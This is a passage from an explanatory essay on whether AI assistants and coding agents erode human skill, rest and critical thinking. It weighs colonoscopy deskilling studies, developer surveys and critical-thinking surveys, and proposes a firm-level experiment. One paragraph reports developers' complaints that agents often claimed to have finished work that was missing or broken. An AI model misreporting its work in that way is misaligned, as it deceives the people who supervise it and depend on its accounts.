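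However, being exposed to AI is not the same as using it. The diaries cover only about a year after ChatGPT's release, and judging by ActivTrak's figures, most people still used AI for only minutes a day two years later. It seems unlikely that using it added nearly four hours to the working week so soon. Jiang and colleagues think AI also lengthened working days over the two decades by monitoring workers more closely, which would be a reason to worry about employers' software rather than assistants.

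The diaries are also too coarse to capture the pauses that matter here. They divide the day into 15-minute blocks, so a prompt sent while a file loads would not appear. Jiang and colleagues count work-related waiting as work, including time spent staring out of the window until a program finishes.

### What phones had already filled

An assistant can take away unfilled time only if a person still has some. Suppose an engineer has a 20-minute walk home and already spends 15 minutes of it on podcasts and messages. If she uses the assistant instead of the podcasts, she loses no unfilled time, and she can lose at most the five minutes that are still free. A study that counts prompts sent during breaks will exaggerate the loss unless it also records what people used to do in those breaks.

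Screens changed leisure long before chatbots appeared. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that younger American men were working less and spending more of their leisure on video games and other computer activities. Their own analysis controls for changes that affected all occupations equally in a given year, which would include much of the spread of smartphones. But if evening phone use grew more among office workers than among bricklayers, and office work is also more exposed to AI, the analysis would not separate the effect of phones from that of AI.

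Ten minutes on a phone and ten minutes with an AI assistant can have different effects, which a measure of total screen time would not show. A worker who watches football clips on her phone has at least set her work aside, as incubation requires. If she asks an assistant about the code she has just approved, she is still working on it, though the extra checking may be more useful than a break. If she asks about her next task, she has set the first one aside but is tiring herself with another.

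### Waiting for agents

People who worry about "instant" answers usually have chatbots in mind. A coding agent may work on a request for minutes or hours, which gives the developer waiting time she would not have if she wrote the code herself. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for supervising such agents, treats waiting as a separate stage of the work. Developers can spend it stepping away, switching to another task or working with another agent.

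Only stepping away would give the engineer an unfilled break, so a count of how often developers choose each would be valuable.

*ParallelPilot* (2026) reports on interviews with 14 people about running several coding agents at once, and concludes that doing so turns waiting time into active supervision. The researchers then built a tool to help with this and tested it on 16 people, who completed more tasks, ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track of them. Some also felt that they knew the code less well once the tool did the tracking. Those developers would have less preparation to draw on if they later had a quiet moment to think.

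A simple model shows how fast the pauses disappear. Suppose each task takes *h* minutes of a developer's attention, after which the agent works alone for *R* minutes. If she runs *N* agents and deals with them at equal intervals, then:

length of each pause = (*R* + *h*)/*N* − *h*

The table uses invented values of 5 minutes of attention and 20 minutes of agent work.

| Agents | Share of her time that is free | Length of each pause |
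|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 60% | 7.5 minutes |
| 3 | 40% | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 4 | 20% | 1 minute 15 seconds |
| 5 | 0% | None |

Adding a second agent reduces her free time by only a quarter but shortens each pause by more than half. With three agents she is still free for 40 per cent of the day, but each pause is too short for a walk. Longer-running agents would restore the pauses if she kept the number of agents fixed. With five agents that each ran for two hours, she would have 20 minutes between tasks. Whether she took those 20 minutes would depend on how many more agents she or her employer thought she could handle.

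Supervision also seems to be tiring, even when agents save work overall. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 83 per cent said that agents reduced their workload and 72 per cent said the same of the mental effort of their tasks. Half of all respondents reported a lighter workload but still rated at least five kinds of supervision as very or extremely demanding. Fortune (2026) reports that a study by Boston Consulting Group linked intense oversight of AI tools to mental fatigue. If oversight does cause fatigue, reviewers may need breaks more than before just to recover.

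About four in ten of the same developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken, and nearly as many said they often got output that was plausible but wrong. These figures reflect the developers' own impressions and leave out any problems they didn't notice.

### Detection rates in Polish colonoscopies

The field study that people cite most often as evidence of lasting harm from AI is about doctors who perform colonoscopies. These doctors examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

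Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used it on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

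The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

But no doctors in the study went without AI throughout, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland, for example, suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed or more tired in the second period, and the study has no record of how long they spent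 looking.

The two groups of patients may also have differed. The second group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised its detection rate. After adjustment for sex, age and reason for referral, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower in the second group. But adjustment can only account for recorded differences, and the reason for referral was missing for more than a third of the patients.

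The results from the days with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Yet a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that this kind of AI raises the rate by about eight points. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that such trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in them may do worse than usual when it is off. A busier clinic, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

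The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods. A loss of incubation did not cause the fall, because a doctor watches a live picture as she withdraws the camera, and if she realises later that a shadow looked odd, the patient has already left. Her job is more like monitoring an agent in real time than reviewing a change to a booking system.

### Later colonoscopy studies

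*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

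| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any loss might be temporary and fade after people stop using AI. That would be good news for doctors, but it would do little to reassure a reviewer who uses an assistant every day and occasionally has to work without it.

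The Norwegian trial's results are also consistent with a loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and the last period came on average almost a year and a half after the first, so ordinary practice could have hidden some harm from AI.

In a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, detection rates did not decline, and they rose among doctors who had started with high rates. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

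*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a published letter, reports a less reassuring result from the same data. Doctors without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the AI draws doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. The study did not assign patients to rooms at random, so the rooms may have received different kinds of patients. If the letter is right, the problem arises while the AI is on. A code reviewer could have the same problem if a bug-finder kept her busy with badly named variables and she missed the double sale.

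Hospitals also have to weigh any loss of skill against what the AI adds. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 US veterans' facilities randomly assigned to receive AI with 97 control facilities. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the facilities assigned AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the control facilities. The study did not test how the doctors performed without AI afterwards. GI & Hepatology News reported that a quarter of the 124 doctors who answered a survey worried about relying on AI too much.

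Suppose a hospital gains 4 points in examinations with AI and loses 6 in those without, roughly the American gain and the Polish loss. It has a net gain if it uses AI in more than 60 per cent of its examinations. The result is less favourable for oversight, because reviewers matter most when the AI fails.

Concern that AI erodes skills has spread faster than evidence that it does. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The colonoscopy studies justify monitoring for such a loss, but their findings differ on whether it happens.

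### Two surveys of critical thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, often appears in arguments that AI weakens people's thinking. It collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers, who said whether they had thought critically in each case and how much effort it had taken. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. People also described a shift from producing work to checking and combining what the AI produced.

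This does not show that confidence in AI, or its use, reduces critical thinking. People may trust an assistant most with routine tasks, such as rewording an email, that need little thought with or without AI. Nobody assigned people or tasks to different levels of AI use, and each person both rated her own confidence and reported her own thinking. Someone who accepts an answer without question may not notice doing so, or may remember a quick glance as a check.

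Reported effort also doesn't measure how many errors people catch. The engineer may catch more flaws with less effort if the assistant has written a good test for the change. Lee and colleagues' results are relevant to how carefully people examine AI output, but the researchers did not ask participants what occurred to them after they had put the work aside.

For *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the UK about their AI use, cognitive offloading and critical thinking. Heavier users scored lower on critical thinking, with a correlation of about −0.68, and offloading appeared to account for much of the link. The correlation is very strong for this kind of research, which is a reason for caution. The randomised experiments on unaided work found much smaller effects, some of them gains.

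Gerlich measured everything in the same survey, so the results fit several explanations. AI may weaken critical thinking, or people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. Age could also explain the link between AI use and lower scores. Younger participants used AI more and scored lower, and if they scored lower for other reasons, use and scores would be correlated even if AI had no effect. A statistical analysis can assume that AI use leads to offloading, which then affects critical thinking, but a single survey cannot confirm that order. Measuring the same people before and after they started using AI would help distinguish these explanations, and giving some of them access at random would help more.

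### Records that could link pauses to missed flaws

A firm could learn more about the engineer's walk from its own records than from any of these surveys. Its review system probably records when she opened a change and when she approved it, and the assistant's logs record when she sent each prompt. Together they show how long she went without the assistant after each approval. The firm would also need to record when someone first noticed each flaw, who it was and what prompted it, whether that was a second reading, a failed test, a customer's complaint or a thought on the way home.

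A firm could test whether breaks from the assistant improve review by choosing days at random on which the assistant accepts no prompts and sends no notifications for an hour after each approval. Comparing evenings of light and heavy assistant use would mislead, because reviewers probably use assistants most on their busiest days, when they may read less carefully anyway. The firm would also have to ask reviewers what they did with the hour, since some would spend it on their phones.

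Suppose reviewers later notice 10 per cent of the flaws they missed on assistant-free days and 5 per cent of those they missed on ordinary days. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, the firm would need about 435 missed flaws from each kind of day. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of flaws at first reading, it would need nearly 2,200 flaws in all, and more if a few reviewers account for most of the late catches. A large software company could collect that many, but the theatre's supplier would have to pool its records with those of other firms.

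Flaws that nobody finds are not logged, so the true share of late catches will be lower than the recorded one. The firm should also record how many flaws reviewers catch at first reading on each kind of day. If a quiet hour left late catches unchanged but improved the next review, the reviewers had needed rest. If late catches rose and catches at first reading stayed the same, the firm would have the first direct evidence that having an assistant in every spare moment makes reviewers miss flaws they would otherwise have noticed.
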